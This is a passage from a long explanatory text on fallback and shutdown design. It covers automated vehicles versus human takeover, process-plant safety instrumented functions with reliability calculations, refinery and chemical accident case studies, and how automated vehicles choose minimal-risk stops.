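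The first argument for automatic fallback is speed. At 130 km/h, a car travels almost 100 metres during an average takeover, while automation that has detected a problem can start braking within a fraction of a second. Aviation has shown the danger of designs that expect too much of people. Boeing assumed that 737 MAX pilots would recognise and counter an unwanted nose-down command within about four seconds. Two crews lost control in 2018 and 2019, and 346 people died.

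Defenders of human backup can cite the same accidents. The software that pushed the nose down was fast and consistent, but it was acting on a false reading from a single sensor. Responding quickly to a misread situation is worse than not responding, and people can sometimes correct a machine's response to bad data. In 2008, the pilots of a Qantas Airbus A330 regained control after its computers, acting on faulty readings, had twice pitched the nose down.

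People often depend on the same instruments as the automation, so they may not catch a sensor fault. The operators at Three Mile Island overrode automation that had responded correctly because they trusted a misleading reading. A person is a useful check on sensors only if they have an independent way to find out what is happening, such as a window, a second instrument or a colleague on the spot. Boeing's revised 737 MAX software compares two sensors and stays inactive if they disagree, and regulators also required pilots to train for the fault in a simulator.

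Consistency and practice also favour automation. Engineers can run an automatic manoeuvre thousands of times before anyone relies on it, and it doesn't degrade with disuse as drivers' skills do. Better automation makes this skill loss worse because drivers have to take over less often, and mostly in harder situations. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster the second time. This suggests that laboratory times understate how long drivers would need on the road, because most of the studies tested each participant more than once.

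Supporters of human backup can answer that training preserves skills, as it does for pilots and reactor operators, and that consistency has a drawback. A software mistake is present in every vehicle that runs the software, while people make different mistakes at different times. These are good arguments for keeping trained staff in a control room or cockpit, but they are much weaker for private drivers, who get no regular simulator sessions and may have been asleep a minute earlier.

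The case for relying on a person is stronger in situations that the designer didn't foresee. A driver may smell burning or understand a police officer's improvised signals when the software has no category for either. An advocate of automatic fallback would reply that the car only has to detect that it can't interpret the situation, and then stop. But this is difficult, since a system that misinterprets the road with high confidence won't trigger its fallback. A person could help there, but only by watching continuously, which a Level 3 car allows the driver to stop doing.

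Some decisions also involve values. A remote operator deciding whether to move a badly placed car, as in the first section, weighs one group's safety against another's. Designers can argue that people should settle such questions in advance, with time to consult those affected, instead of leaving them to one person under pressure. That works for recurring conflicts, such as whether to block a lane or mount a pavement, but in rare ones somebody still has to judge whether the general rule fits the case.

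Much of this disagreement is about how much time the person has. People do best when they can compare evidence, ask others and reconsider, which they can often do in half an hour but not in three seconds.

### Stabilising first and deciding afterwards

Many designs therefore have automation stabilize the situation first, then leave people to decide what to do next. Under the United Nations lane-keeping rules, the system switches itself off once the car has stopped, and the car may not move again without manual input. HSE similarly says that an automatic trip in a plant shouldn't reset itself without good justification and should show operators that it has acted.

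The division is less clear when the person is already there and wants to intervene during the manoeuvre. In *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles*, Karakaya (2024) ran four studies of this phase, including a video survey of which manoeuvres drivers preferred and a test of allowing or blocking their interventions. Drivers often wanted a different manoeuvre from the one the car chose, which was the main reason they took over.

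Their preference may be right. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), automation under the new UN rules must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Such a driver might well continue to the next exit instead of stopping in a live lane. But a driver who has just looked up may steer into a car that the automation had detected. Karakaya found that giving drivers information about traffic in the neighbouring lanes could reduce the risk of a collision.

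Under the lane-keeping rules, the driver can override the system during the stop, but the force needed on the steering wheel depends partly on whether the driver appears attentive, for instance by looking at the road or the mirrors. If the car detects that the driver's input is about to cause a collision, it may weaken or ignore that input.

An average response time is as misleading for remote operators as it is for drivers. Suppose an operator answers a stopped vehicle's call in 2 minutes on average, but 1 call in 100 takes 20 minutes because the staff are busy or the connection is down. A battery that powers the hazard lights and the radio for 10 minutes would easily outlast the average wait, but some vehicles would lose both before anyone answered.

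## Automatic shutdown in process plants

Most oil, gas and chemical plants can shut down without waiting for an operator when something goes wrong. The shutdown consists of many separate protective actions, called safety instrumented functions (SIFs). A SIF has sensors that measure a condition such as pressure, a logic solver (usually a dedicated safety computer) that compares the measurements with a limit, and final elements, such as valves or circuit breakers, that carry out the action.

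### From the pressure sensor to the closed valve

Lundteigen describes a typical SIF that protects a tank against overpressure, taken from a Norwegian offshore guideline. A transmitter on the tank sends its reading to the logic solver, commonly as a current between 4 and 20 milliamps. If the pressure reaches a first limit, called "high", the operators get an alarm. At a second limit, called "high high", the SIF closes a shutdown valve.

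In normal operation, the logic solver supplies current to a solenoid valve, a small valve operated by an electromagnet. While the current flows, the solenoid valve feeds compressed air to the larger shutdown valve, and the air holds that valve open against a spring. When the process pressure reaches "high high", the logic solver switches the current off. The solenoid valve then lets the air out, and the spring pushes the shutdown valve closed.

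Engineers call this design *de-energise-to-trip*. Like the railway air brake, it fails to a safe state, so a cut cable, a dead power supply or a burst air hose closes the valve just as a real trip would. If the wire from the transmitter breaks, the current falls to zero, outside the 4 to 20 milliamp range, so the logic solver can detect the fault and trip.

Other failures give no such sign. The dangerous failures that *Reliability and Safety Analysis* (Lundteigen, 2026) lists for these parts include a transmitter that reads too low and a shutdown valve that sticks open or leaks when closed. A transmitter stuck at 12 milliamps looks the same as a working one when the process is steady.

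Some protective actions, such as running a fire pump, need energy, so they have to be *energise-to-trip*. Designers also often choose this arrangement for systems that flood a room with extinguishing gas, because a blown fuse should not release the gas onto people working there. However, a cut cable then disables the protection without warning, so designers have to include monitoring for wiring breaks and provide local batteries or stored pressure.

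### Independence and the levels of shutdown

A plant also has an ordinary control system, which adjusts valves and pumps to keep the process steady. Accidents often start when this system fails, so a SIF should not share a sensor or computer with it. HSE does not let companies claim that the control system fails dangerously less than once per 100,000 hours, or about 11 years. It treats that failure as a possible cause of the accident and does not count the control system as protection against it.

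Full independence means separate sensors, logic solvers and final elements. Norwegian offshore rules require two independent levels of protection for process equipment. The second is usually a mechanical relief valve, which the pressure pushes open without electricity or software. Where a relief valve won't work, a plant can install a second instrumented system, preferably with a different type of sensor and hard-wired logic instead of a programmable controller.

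When space is short, plants sometimes compromise by having two shutdown systems share one large valve. Each system has its own solenoid valve, arranged so that the more important system can still close the large valve if the other's solenoid valve sticks. If the large valve itself jams, neither system can close it.

On an offshore platform, the process shutdown system (PSD) normally acts first. It closes valves and stops rotating machinery around the affected equipment but leaves the electricity on. If that isn't enough, the emergency shutdown system (ESD) acts on the whole facility. It can stop the main generators, start the emergency generator and disconnect non-essential equipment that might ignite a gas leak. Staff can trigger the ESD with push buttons around the platform, and so can the fire and gas detection system.

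The emergency shutdown (ESD) has three levels, which in increasing order of severity are ESD2, ESD1 and abandon platform shutdown (APS). At APS, everyone gathers and prepares to evacuate. Each level triggers the one below it, and ESD2 triggers the process shutdown (PSD). The levels let staff avoid a bigger shutdown than they need, since each step up can remove something people still rely on, such as power. Norwegian rules also require manual controls that work independently of the programmable parts, so that a software fault cannot block a shutdown.

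### Safety integrity levels

Engineers express how reliable a SIF must be as a safety integrity level (SIL). The general standard, IEC 61508, defines four levels. Engineers use the average probability of failure on demand (PFD) as the measure if the plant needs the function no more than once a year on average, and the rate of dangerous failures per hour if it needs the function more often or continuously.

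| SIL | PFD | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

The required SIL follows from the layer-of-protection analysis in the previous section. Suppose a vessel would overpressurise once in 10 years and its relief valve fails 1 time in 100. Without a SIF, the vessel would rupture about once in 1,000 years. If the company accepts one rupture in 200,000 years, the SIF may fail on no more than 1 demand in 200, a PFD of 0.005, which falls in SIL 2.

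Process plants mostly use SIL 1 and 2 because several layers of protection each reduce the risk. Railway signalling needs SIL 4 for its critical functions because it has no comparable layers. Lundteigen cautions that a higher SIL does not always improve safety, because the equipment becomes more complex, harder to maintain and more likely to stop production.

The PFD also covers only part of what a SIL requires, because it describes only random hardware failures. A systematic error, such as a wrongly specified trip limit or a bad calibration procedure, can disable every copy of a device. The standard tries to prevent such errors through rules for design, testing and maintenance.

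### Calculating the probability of failure on demand

A single channel, such as one transmitter, might have a dangerous undetected failure rate λ of 10⁻⁶ per hour, or one failure in about 114 years. "Undetected" means the device's self-tests miss the fault, so it stays hidden until someone tests the channel. If staff test the channel once a year, the test interval τ is 8,760 hours.

The chance that the channel has failed by t hours after a test is about λt. It rises from zero just after one test to λτ just before the next, so its average is half of λτ:

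*PFD (one channel) = λτ/2 = 10⁻⁶ × 8,760 / 2 ≈ 4.4 × 10⁻³*

The channel would fail on about 1 demand in 230, assuming that each test finds every fault and that staff repair each fault immediately.

With two channels, the designer can let either one trip the plant, which is called one-out-of-two (1oo2) voting. The function then fails only if both channels have failed. For independent faults, the chance of that at time t is (λt)², which averages (λτ)²/3 over the year. Squaring the single-channel average would give only (λτ)²/4. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using FTA*, point out that most software multiplies averages this way and so gives an overly optimistic answer. The error arises because both channels are most likely to have failed at the same time of year, just before the test.

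Some failures are not independent. A technician may miscalibrate both transmitters, or the same deposit may block both of their connections to the tank. The usual method assumes that a fixed share of failures, β, disables every channel at once. With β at 5%:

*PFD (1oo2) ≈ (λτ)²/3 + βλτ/2 ≈ 2.56 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 2.4 × 10⁻⁴*

In two-out-of-three voting, or 2oo3, the plant trips when at least two of three channels call for it. The function fails if any two have failed, and three different pairs can do so. The independent part is therefore three times as large as for 1oo2:

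*PFD (2oo3) ≈ (λτ)² + βλτ/2 ≈ 7.67 × 10⁻⁵ + 2.19 × 10⁻⁴ ≈ 3.0 × 10⁻⁴*

Both formulas leave out a factor of (1 − β)² in the first term, a common simplification that makes the results slightly pessimistic.

If all failures were independent, the second channel would make the function about 170 times more reliable. With a 5% common-cause share (β), it is only about 18 times more reliable, and shared causes account for roughly 90% of the remaining failures. A third channel in one-out-of-three voting would only lower the PFD from 2.4 to 2.2 × 10⁻⁴. Reducing β, for instance by using different types of sensor or having different people calibrate them, would help much more. But engineers often estimate β from a checklist, and if the true share were 10%, the two-channel PFD would almost double.

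The calculation also leaves out the time when the function is deliberately disabled. To test a transmitter, staff isolate it from the process, block the function's output so that the plant keeps running, and apply pressure up to the trip limit. Lundteigen (2007) questions why engineers leave such downtime out of the estimate. If staff block the whole function for 8 hours a year while the plant runs, it is unavailable for 0.09% of the time, almost four times the 1oo2 figure.

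The PFD of a complete SIF is roughly the sum of the PFDs of its parts. Suppose the sensors use 2oo3 voting, the logic solver has a PFD of 10⁻⁴, and a single shutdown valve has twice the dangerous failure rate of one sensor. The total is 9.2 × 10⁻³, which is in the SIL 2 range. The valve contributes 8.8 × 10⁻³ of that, so better sensors would barely reduce it. Adding a second valve in the same pipe, with the same 5% common-cause share, would cut the total to about 9.4 × 10⁻⁴, just inside the SIL 3 range. HSE notes that the actuators, which include the valves, are often the least reliable part of a trip.

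### Spurious trips and two-out-of-three voting

On these numbers, 1oo2 is slightly safer than 2oo3 and needs one fewer sensor. Plants often choose 2oo3 anyway to reduce spurious trips, in which the protection acts without any real danger.

Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, give formulas for how often this happens. Let λ<sub>SO</sub> be the rate at which a single channel calls for a trip by mistake. In a 1oo2 group, either channel can stop the plant, so the rate doubles:

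*Spurious trip rate (1oo2) ≈ 2λ<sub>SO</sub>*

In a 2oo3 group, a second channel has to fail before staff have repaired the first, unless one cause affects them together:

*Spurious trip rate (2oo3) ≈ 6[(1 − β)λ<sub>SO</sub>]² × repair time + βλ<sub>SO</sub>*

If λ<sub>SO</sub> is also 10⁻⁶ per hour, β is 5% and a repair takes 24 hours, the first term is tiny, so the rate is about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. The β for spurious trips can differ from the β for dangerous failures. A stuck actuator, for example, can prevent a valve from closing but can't cause it to close.

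The difference matters more across a whole plant. The last column below assumes 200 such sensor groups.

| Voting | PFD | Spurious trips per hour | Spurious trips in a plant with 200 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel | 4.4 × 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 1.8 a year |
| One-out-of-two | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 a year |
| Two-out-of-two | 8.5 × 10⁻³ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 11 years |
| Two-out-of-three | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 11 years |

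Two-out-of-two voting prevents spurious trips but is almost twice as likely as a single channel to miss a real danger, since a failure in either channel can block the trip. Two-out-of-three voting is only slightly less safe than one-out-of-two and has about one-fortieth as many spurious trips. A group that trips when k of its n channels agree can tolerate n − k dangerous failures and k − 1 spurious ones, so it needs at least three channels to tolerate one of each.

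A third channel also makes maintenance easier. Staff can take one transmitter out for testing while the other two protect the plant. If the system detects a faulty channel, it can switch the remaining two to 1oo2 voting until someone repairs the fault.

Voting helps less with valves than with sensors. Two valves in one pipe form a 1oo2 group because either one can stop the flow, so adding the second valve doubles the rate of spurious closures. Voting also doesn't help when every sensor detects the same misleading thing. Lundteigen and Rausand give the examples of a reflection of the sun that looks like a fire and a real flame from someone welding.

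### When a spurious trip is not a safe failure

IEC 61508 classifies a failure as safe if it triggers the protection unnecessarily, putting the equipment into its safe state. This makes sense for judging whether the protection will work when needed, because a valve that closes by mistake has still stopped the flow, whereas one that jams open has left the plant unprotected.

However, a device can score better under this classification without being any safer. The standard bases the amount of redundancy a device needs partly on its *safe failure fraction*, the share of all failures that are either safe or detected by self-tests. Suppose a device has dangerous undetected failures at 10⁻⁶ per hour, safe failures at the same rate, and no others. Its fraction is 50%. If safe failures become nine times as frequent, the fraction rises to 90%, although the device is no more likely to work in an emergency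 and now stops the plant nine times as often.

IEC 61511, the safety standard for process plants, requires designers to estimate how often spurious trips will happen and take this into account. OREDA, a collection of offshore reliability data, counts them as critical failures because they interrupt production.

A spurious trip can also be dangerous. If the outlet valve of a separator (a vessel that splits oil, gas and water) closes by mistake while the inlet stays open, the vessel can fill or its pressure can rise. Another protective function then has to respond.

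More often, false trips do harm later, because operators who have seen many of them lose confidence in the system and may bypass it. Bypassing a function for one week a year makes it unavailable almost 2% of the time, which would move the single-channel example from SIL 2 to SIL 1. Each sudden stop also stresses the equipment, and staff then have to restart the plant.

Whether an extra channel is worth its extra spurious trips depends on how often the real danger occurs. If it occurs once in 10 years, changing from one channel to 1oo2 prevents about 0.0004 accidents a year and adds about 0.009 spurious trips. The change reduces risk as long as fewer than about 1 in 20 of those trips lead to an equally bad accident. If the danger occurs once in 1,000 years, the break-even point is about 1 in 2,000, so the hazards of restarting matter much more.

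### The evidence on startups and shutdowns

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), which investigates chemical accidents, published a digest on these hazards in 2018. According to the digest, incidents occur five times more often during startup than in normal operation, and half of refinery incidents happen during startups, shutdowns and other infrequent events. Both figures are widely repeated.

The first figure comes from a 1995 book by the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an industry group. The book cites a 1992 collection of large property losses, so the figure is more than 30 years old and based on expensive accidents. Its wording is ambiguous. If it means that an hour of startup is five times as dangerous as an hour of normal operation, and a plant spends 2% of its time starting up, then startups cause about 9% of all incidents during startup and normal operation. If it means that startups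 produce five times as many incidents in total, they cause 83%. The digest's statement that most incidents happen during startup fits only the second reading.

The second figure comes from Ostrowski and Keim's 2010 article in Chemical Processing, *Tame Your Transient Operations*. A typical refinery or petrochemical plant, according to the article, spends less than 10% of its time in transient operations, yet they account for more than half of its incidents. An hour of transient operation would then be at least nine times as likely to produce an incident as an hour of steady running. Safety+Health's *CSB spotlights process unit startups, shutdowns in new ‘Safety Digest’* describes the study behind the article as led by ExxonMobil.

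Insurance data also link large losses to transient operations such as startup. *The Hazards of Transient Operations* (Clarke, 2022) reviews 140 losses at oil, gas and petrochemical plants, each above $50 million. It cites a 2016 analysis in which failures in operating the plant were the main cause of 57% of losses. Of those, 63% happened during transient operations, or about 36% of all losses in that analysis, and startup was by far the most common trigger. Clarke's review leaves out accidents that hurt many people but did little damage, and those about which insurers knew too little.

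These sources all start from accidents and don't count the startups and shutdowns that went well, so they can't be used to estimate the chance that a particular restart will end badly. An expert interviewed in Chemical Processing's *What Is the Best Way to Manage Transient Operations* knew of no general statistics on refinery shutdowns. The sources' figures also combine planned shutdowns, emergencies and sometimes equipment changes, so they are a poor guide to the effect of one additional spurious trip.

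The direction of the effect is still plausible, because temperatures, flows and valve positions change during a transition. Staff may also have to bypass some trips temporarily, such as a low-flow trip before the flow has started. Clarke adds that modern plants run for so long between shutdowns that operators may go years without practising one, and that hazard studies concentrate on steady operation.

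Equipment on standby can be dangerous too. At the Williams plant in Geismar, Louisiana, a spare heat exchanger had stood isolated for 16 months when staff prepared to use it in June 2013. Propane had entered it unnoticed, and closed valves cut the exchanger off from the relief system. When hot water began to flow through it, the propane expanded and burst the exchanger within about three minutes, killing two people. The plant had no written procedure for switching exchangers, and its hazard reviews had focused on normal operation.

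### The Torrance refinery explosion

An automatic shutdown can also leave a plant in a state that nobody has properly defined. The CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) describes how this happened in California in February 2015.

The accident began in a fluid catalytic cracking unit, which uses a hot powdered catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products such as gasoline. The powder circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbon vapour and a regenerator, where air burns off carbon deposits. To prevent uncontrolled mixing of hydrocarbons and air, a slide valve in each of the two connecting pipes controls the flow of powder.

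At 12:50 on Monday 16 February, vibration in the expander, a turbine driven by the regenerator's exhaust gas, reached its limit. The control system automatically put the unit into an idle mode that ExxonMobil called "Safe Park". It stopped the oil feed and the air blower, closed both slide valves and sent steam into the reactor. But hydrocarbons kept circulating in the main column, a distillation tower connected to the reactor. The electrostatic precipitator also stayed on. It removes dust from the exhaust with electrically charged plates, and it sparks in normal use.

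Two barriers were supposed to keep the hydrocarbons away from those sparks. Catalyst would pile up on the closed slide valves and form a plug, and steam would hold the reactor at a higher pressure than the main column. The first barrier failed within minutes because the catalyst ran through the valve below the reactor. Six years of abrasive powder had worn the valve, leaving a gap of about 16 square inches (100 square centimetres) even when it was fully closed.

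The valve had throttled a flow throughout those years, but Safe Park required it to seal. ExxonMobil classed it as safety-critical and tested it by partly closing it while the unit ran, which showed that it could move but not that it could seal. In its own documents, the company assumed repairs every four to five years. When it reviewed erosion in the valve, it listed only a financial consequence because it considered only normal operation.

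Operators tried four times to restart the expander. On Tuesday, managers decided to open it for inspection while the unit stayed in Safe Park. Engineers had written an exception to the normal safety rules for a similar job in 2012, and the managers reused it. One manager took the document to five others individually for approval, and none of them checked whether conditions were still the same.

On Wednesday morning, steam was escaping from an opening beside the expander where workers needed to fit a metal plate. Managers already knew that the slide valve was leaking, and one had asked in written notes whether this invalidated the exception. To protect the workers, a supervisor had the main steam flow reduced. By 7:16, it had fallen from about 9 tonnes an hour to 3.4. The 2012 document allowed as little as 0.9 tonnes an hour, a figure nobody had supported with a calculation. An operator who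 asked whether it should be much higher was told that the engineers had looked at it.

A similar flow had caused no trouble in 2012, when the catalyst plug held. This time the plug was missing, and a leaking heat exchanger had roughly doubled the pressure in the main column. Hydrocarbons flowed backwards into the reactor, through the eroded valve and on towards the precipitator. A supervisor's personal gas alarm sounded at 8:07, but work continued until several more went off at about 8:40. Operators then raised the steam flow to about 16 tonnes an hour, but it was too late to stop the precipitator from exploding at 8:48.

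Four contractors suffered minor injuries while running away. A large piece of debris landed on scaffolding around two tanks that contained highly toxic hydrofluoric acid.

The unit nominally had two barriers, but the leaking valve undermined both. It let the catalyst escape, and it let through steam that endangered the workers, so the staff turned the steam down.

The instruments also measured the wrong things. Staff inferred from the valve's position that a plug existed, and from steam flow that the reactor pressure was high enough. The CSB recommends measuring the catalyst level and the pressure difference directly. The precipitator had carbon monoxide detectors because engineers assumed that any escaping hydrocarbons would partly burn in the regenerator and produce carbon monoxide. In Safe Park, the regenerator was too cool for them to burn, so the detectors gave no warning.

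ExxonMobil had written procedures for entering and leaving Safe Park but none for operating in it, and had set no limits that would require a full shutdown. Staff kept the unit idling partly because it could restart sooner and partly because they thought a full shutdown would be more dangerous. The accident statistics give the second reason some general support, but in this case the idle state's first barrier had already failed, and nobody had analysed whether steam alone was enough.

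Three years later, a similar unit exploded at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin, during a planned shutdown for maintenance. Insurance Journal's *Regulators* (2023) reports that 36 workers were injured and 2,500 residents evacuated. This time, air flowed into the hydrocarbon side, according to a CSB update. The precipitator was already off, so removing that ignition source was not enough to prevent an explosion. Ordinary wear had again made the slide valve unfit to act as a seal. CSB's *Husky Investigation Update* describes the valve as eroded, "but not abnormally".

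Some refineries have a second slide valve that closes only in the idle mode, so daily use doesn't wear it down. After the Husky refinery explosion, the CSB asked the refinery's owner to monitor pressures and catalyst levels during transitions and to decide in advance what staff must do if these readings leave the safe range. Such measures would turn an idle mode like Safe Park into a defined fallback, with a further shutdown if that mode becomes unsafe.

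### Reactions that continue after a shutdown

Closing the feed valve doesn't stop a reaction if the ingredients are already in the vessel. Many reactions release heat and speed up as they get hotter, while cooling increases much more slowly. Above some temperature, the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling can remove it, and the reaction runs away.

Suppose a batch at 60 °C releases 100 kilowatts, and the heat release doubles with every 10 degrees. Coolant at 50 °C removes 10 kilowatts for each degree the batch is above 50 °C. At 60 °C, heating and cooling balance. At 65 °C, the reaction releases about 141 kilowatts and the coolant removes 150, so the batch returns to 60 °C. At 75 °C, the reaction releases about 283 kilowatts and the coolant removes only 250. The point of no return is 70 °C, where heat release and cooling both equal 200 kilowatts.

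Suppose the cooling fails completely at 60 °C, and warming the batch by one degree takes 25 megajoules, as it would for roughly 10 tonnes of an organic liquid. The first 10 degrees of warming take about 30 minutes, the next 10 take 15, and the next 10 take less than 8. The batch recovers if the cooling comes back after 20 minutes, but after 40 minutes it is at about 76 °C and the same cooling can no longer control it.

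For this batch, shutting everything off would cause the accident that the shutdown was meant to prevent. The safe response is to keep the cooling and the stirrer running until the reaction has finished, or to add an inhibitor, a chemical that slows or stops the reaction. Cooling the batch enough to pause the reaction may leave unreacted material that reacts all at once when someone warms it again.

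HSE points out that losing any one of the cooling, the stirring or the inhibitor can be dangerous. For example, if a stirrer loses its blades, the batch no longer passes its heat to the cooling surface. The inhibitor tank must be full, and the inhibitor has to mix with the batch, which is difficult if the same power cut has stopped the stirrer. HSE advises measuring the stirrer's torque, because a shaft without blades still turns at normal speed. It also advises measuring the flow of cooling water, because a pump can run without moving any. A spring can open the inhibitor valve when the power fails, but the plant still needs stored gas pressure or gravity to move the inhibitor into the batch.

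A chemical can also become dangerous long after a shutdown. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been out of use for five weeks with about 1,200 gallons of mononitrotoluene, a chemical used in dyes, still inside. Steam leaked through closed valves and slowly heated it until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three people. The digest recommends monitoring temperature and pressure while equipment is on standby, and defining when staff must empty it.

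A vessel that receives material during a shutdown needs the same attention. At BP Amoco's plant in Augusta, Georgia, in 2001, a failed startup sent an unusually large amount of partly reacted plastic into a tank meant for such diversions. The plastic kept decomposing there, and the resulting gas made it foam into the pipes, where it hardened and blocked the vent. When workers began to open the tank about 12 hours after the startup attempt, the pressure blew off the cover and killed three of them.

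At the Formosa plant in Illiopolis, Illinois, a safety interlock blocked an emergency procedure. The plant's reactors made PVC in a reaction that gives off heat. If a batch overheated, the operator could increase the cooling, add inhibitor or vent the reactor. As a last resort, the operator could connect the reactor to an empty neighbouring one through the valves at the bottom. But the interlock kept the bottom valve shut whenever the reactor was under pressure, as it would be in that emergency, so the plant had air hoses for overriding the interlock.

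In April 2004, an operator cleaning one reactor apparently went to the wrong one and used the override to open it in the middle of a batch. The escaping vapour exploded and killed five people. A 1992 hazard review under the previous owner had recommended that a supervisor watch every use of the override and that the hoses be replaced with something more robust. After taking over the plant, Formosa eliminated the position of group leader, which included overseeing such bypasses.

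## How an automated vehicle chooses and makes a minimal-risk stop

A plant's protective system usually has one fixed action for each trip limit, but an automated vehicle has to choose its action while moving, because the best place to stop depends on the road, the traffic and what has gone wrong. The vehicle has to detect that it can't continue, check what still works, choose a stop it can still make, and warn people nearby while it brakes.

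ISO 23793-1, *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), is the international standard for the minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) in cars and other light vehicles at Levels 3 to 5. Under the standard, an MRM is used only when the automation cannot keep driving. A temporary pause because conditions have changed is not an MRM, as long as the vehicle stays within its operational design domain (ODD). Once an MRM has started, the automation cannot return to normal driving by itself.

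### What triggers the stop

ISO gives three examples of triggers: a failure in the automation or the vehicle, a risk of leaving the ODD, and a Level 3 user who does not take over when asked. The standard does not cover how to detect a failure or decide when to start the manoeuvre, because the industry has not agreed on how to classify the many possible causes.

Kröger and Brettin sort nearly 30 causes for privately owned cars into three groups. The first group covers driving failures inside the ODD. It includes broken sensors, software errors, power loss and collisions, as well as lost radio connections and sudden changes in the surroundings, such as flash ice or a fog bank. These causes leave the vehicle in very different conditions. A car with a failed power supply may have lost its steering, while a car facing fog may be fully functional.

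The second group covers the limits of the ODD, for example when a car reaches the end of its permitted roads and the driver hasn't taken over. The vehicle can often detect such a limit in advance, and the European Commission requires fully automated vehicles to anticipate it. Designers prepare the fallback for conditions inside the ODD. Brettin and colleagues point out that a vehicle that crosses the limit without detecting it might still drive well enough but no longer be able to make a minimal-risk stop if something then fails.

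Kröger and Brettin added the third group for events that the designers did not consider. It includes hazards stronger than they assumed, combinations that nobody imagined, and passengers who behave badly. Because no sensor can directly detect that an event is unforeseen, the automation can only look for side effects, such as conflicting readings from two sensors or a route planner that finds no acceptable path.

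People can cover part of this gap. The European Commission requires that passengers have a way to request a minimal-risk stop. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, also counts remote termination, where someone at a distance disables the automation, as a trigger.

An oversensitive trigger can strand a working car, since the manoeuvre doesn't reverse itself. Brettin and colleagues describe a vehicle whose ODD ends at 90% humidity. On a day when the humidity hovers around that value, the vehicle could cross the limit repeatedly. Designers can require the condition to last for a couple of seconds before it triggers a stop, but at 130 km/h the vehicle travels 72 metres in two seconds.

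Waiting is much less risky at low speed. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) covers automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. If a positioning error makes the car appear to have left its permitted area, it may continue once it has confirmed its position. If it detects damage or misuse, it must go directly to a minimal risk condition (MRC).

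### What the vehicle can still do

After a fault, the vehicle must work out which stops are still possible. Under the 2022 European rules, it must diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still perform the entire driving task. If a fault doesn't significantly reduce its performance, it may keep driving as long as it responds safely. If it can no longer perform the task, it must stop. If the fault affects steering or braking, the manoeuvre must allow for the remaining steering or braking capability.

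The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), an interim industry paper, bases the choice of stop on the environment as well as the vehicle's condition. Road conditions can reduce a vehicle's capability as much as a fault can. A car that brakes at 4 metres per second squared on a dry road may brake at only 1 on ice. From 130 km/h, it would need about 650 metres and 36 seconds to stop on that ice.

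ISO distinguishes stops in a traffic lane from stops on the road shoulder. There are two basic kinds of traffic-lane stop. In a *straight stop*, the car brakes but does not steer to follow the lane. In an *in-lane stop*, it steers to stay within the lane as it slows. ISO 23793-1 sets detailed requirements only for these two. Kröger and Brettin describe a draft second part of the standard that covers the shoulder stop.

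| Stop | Sensing needed | Steering needed | Braking needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Ideally the road ahead, to avoid hitting something | Only enough to keep the car stable | Controlled braking to a standstill | For the brakes, and for any sensors in use |
| In-lane stop | Lane boundaries and the road ahead | Small corrections to follow the lane | Controlled braking to a standstill | For brakes, steering, sensors and computer until the car stops |
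| Shoulder stop | Also neighbouring lanes, traffic behind and the shoulder itself | One or more lane changes | Braking timed to reach a clear space | The same, often for longer, and sometimes for the motor |

A straight stop works best at low speed or on a straight road. On a bend with a radius of 1,000 metres, a car that brakes from 130 km/h at 4 metres per second squared without following the curve stops about 13 metres to the side of its lane. From 60 km/h, it stops about 60 centimetres to the side.

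An in-lane stop avoids this if the car can tell where its lane is. The car doesn't always need painted lines, since ISO also accepts lane boundaries that a vehicle infers from crash barriers, magnetic markers or its position on a digital map. A car with dirty cameras but good positioning may still be able to follow the bend.

To reach the shoulder, the car usually has to cross other lanes. Suppose it has slowed to 60 km/h and needs 5 seconds to change lanes, while traffic in the next lane is travelling at 130 km/h. A vehicle in that lane gains almost 100 metres on it during the lane change. The car's sensors must detect vehicles at least that far behind, or the car must rely on the other driver to brake. If the shoulder begins a kilometre ahead, all the equipment needed to get there at 60 km/h has to work for another minute.

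### Choosing where to stop

Once the vehicle has ruled out the stops it can't perform, it has to compare the remaining ones. Each has a risk during the manoeuvre and a further risk while the vehicle stands there:

*risk of a stop = risk of the manoeuvre + risk per hour at the stopping place × hours until help clears it*

Suppose that, on an arbitrary scale, stopping in the lane carries a risk of 1 for the manoeuvre and 10 per hour afterwards. Stopping on the shoulder carries a risk of 3 for the manoeuvre, because of the lane change, and 0.5 per hour afterwards. If help takes half an hour, the total risk is 6 for the lane and 3.25 for the shoulder, so the car should pull over. If a patrol can clear the car in 10 minutes, the totals are about 2.7 and 3.1, so stopping in the lane is slightly better.

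A fault can also change where the car should stop. If the rear-facing sensors fail and this raises the risk of changing lanes to 8, the car should stop in its lane even if help takes half an hour to arrive.

A car can't calculate these numbers precisely in the second or two available, so a designer may prefer a fixed order, such as exit first, then shoulder, then lane. Kröger and Brettin cite earlier work that recommends ranking minimal risk conditions by how restrictive they are. A fixed order is easier to test, but it will sometimes send a car across two busy lanes to reach a shoulder it didn't need.

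Stopping on the shoulder also has drawbacks. ISO defines the shoulder partly as space for emergency vehicles to bypass congestion, so a stopped car there may block an ambulance. Pulling over can also be the wrong response after a collision, as in 2023, when a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian while pulling over.

The best type of stop can change during the manoeuvre. If the steering starts to fail on the way to the shoulder, the car may have to stop in its lane. A car that is stopping in its lane may be able to pull over if a gap opens in traffic. ISO 23793-1 includes rules for changing from one type of stop to another.

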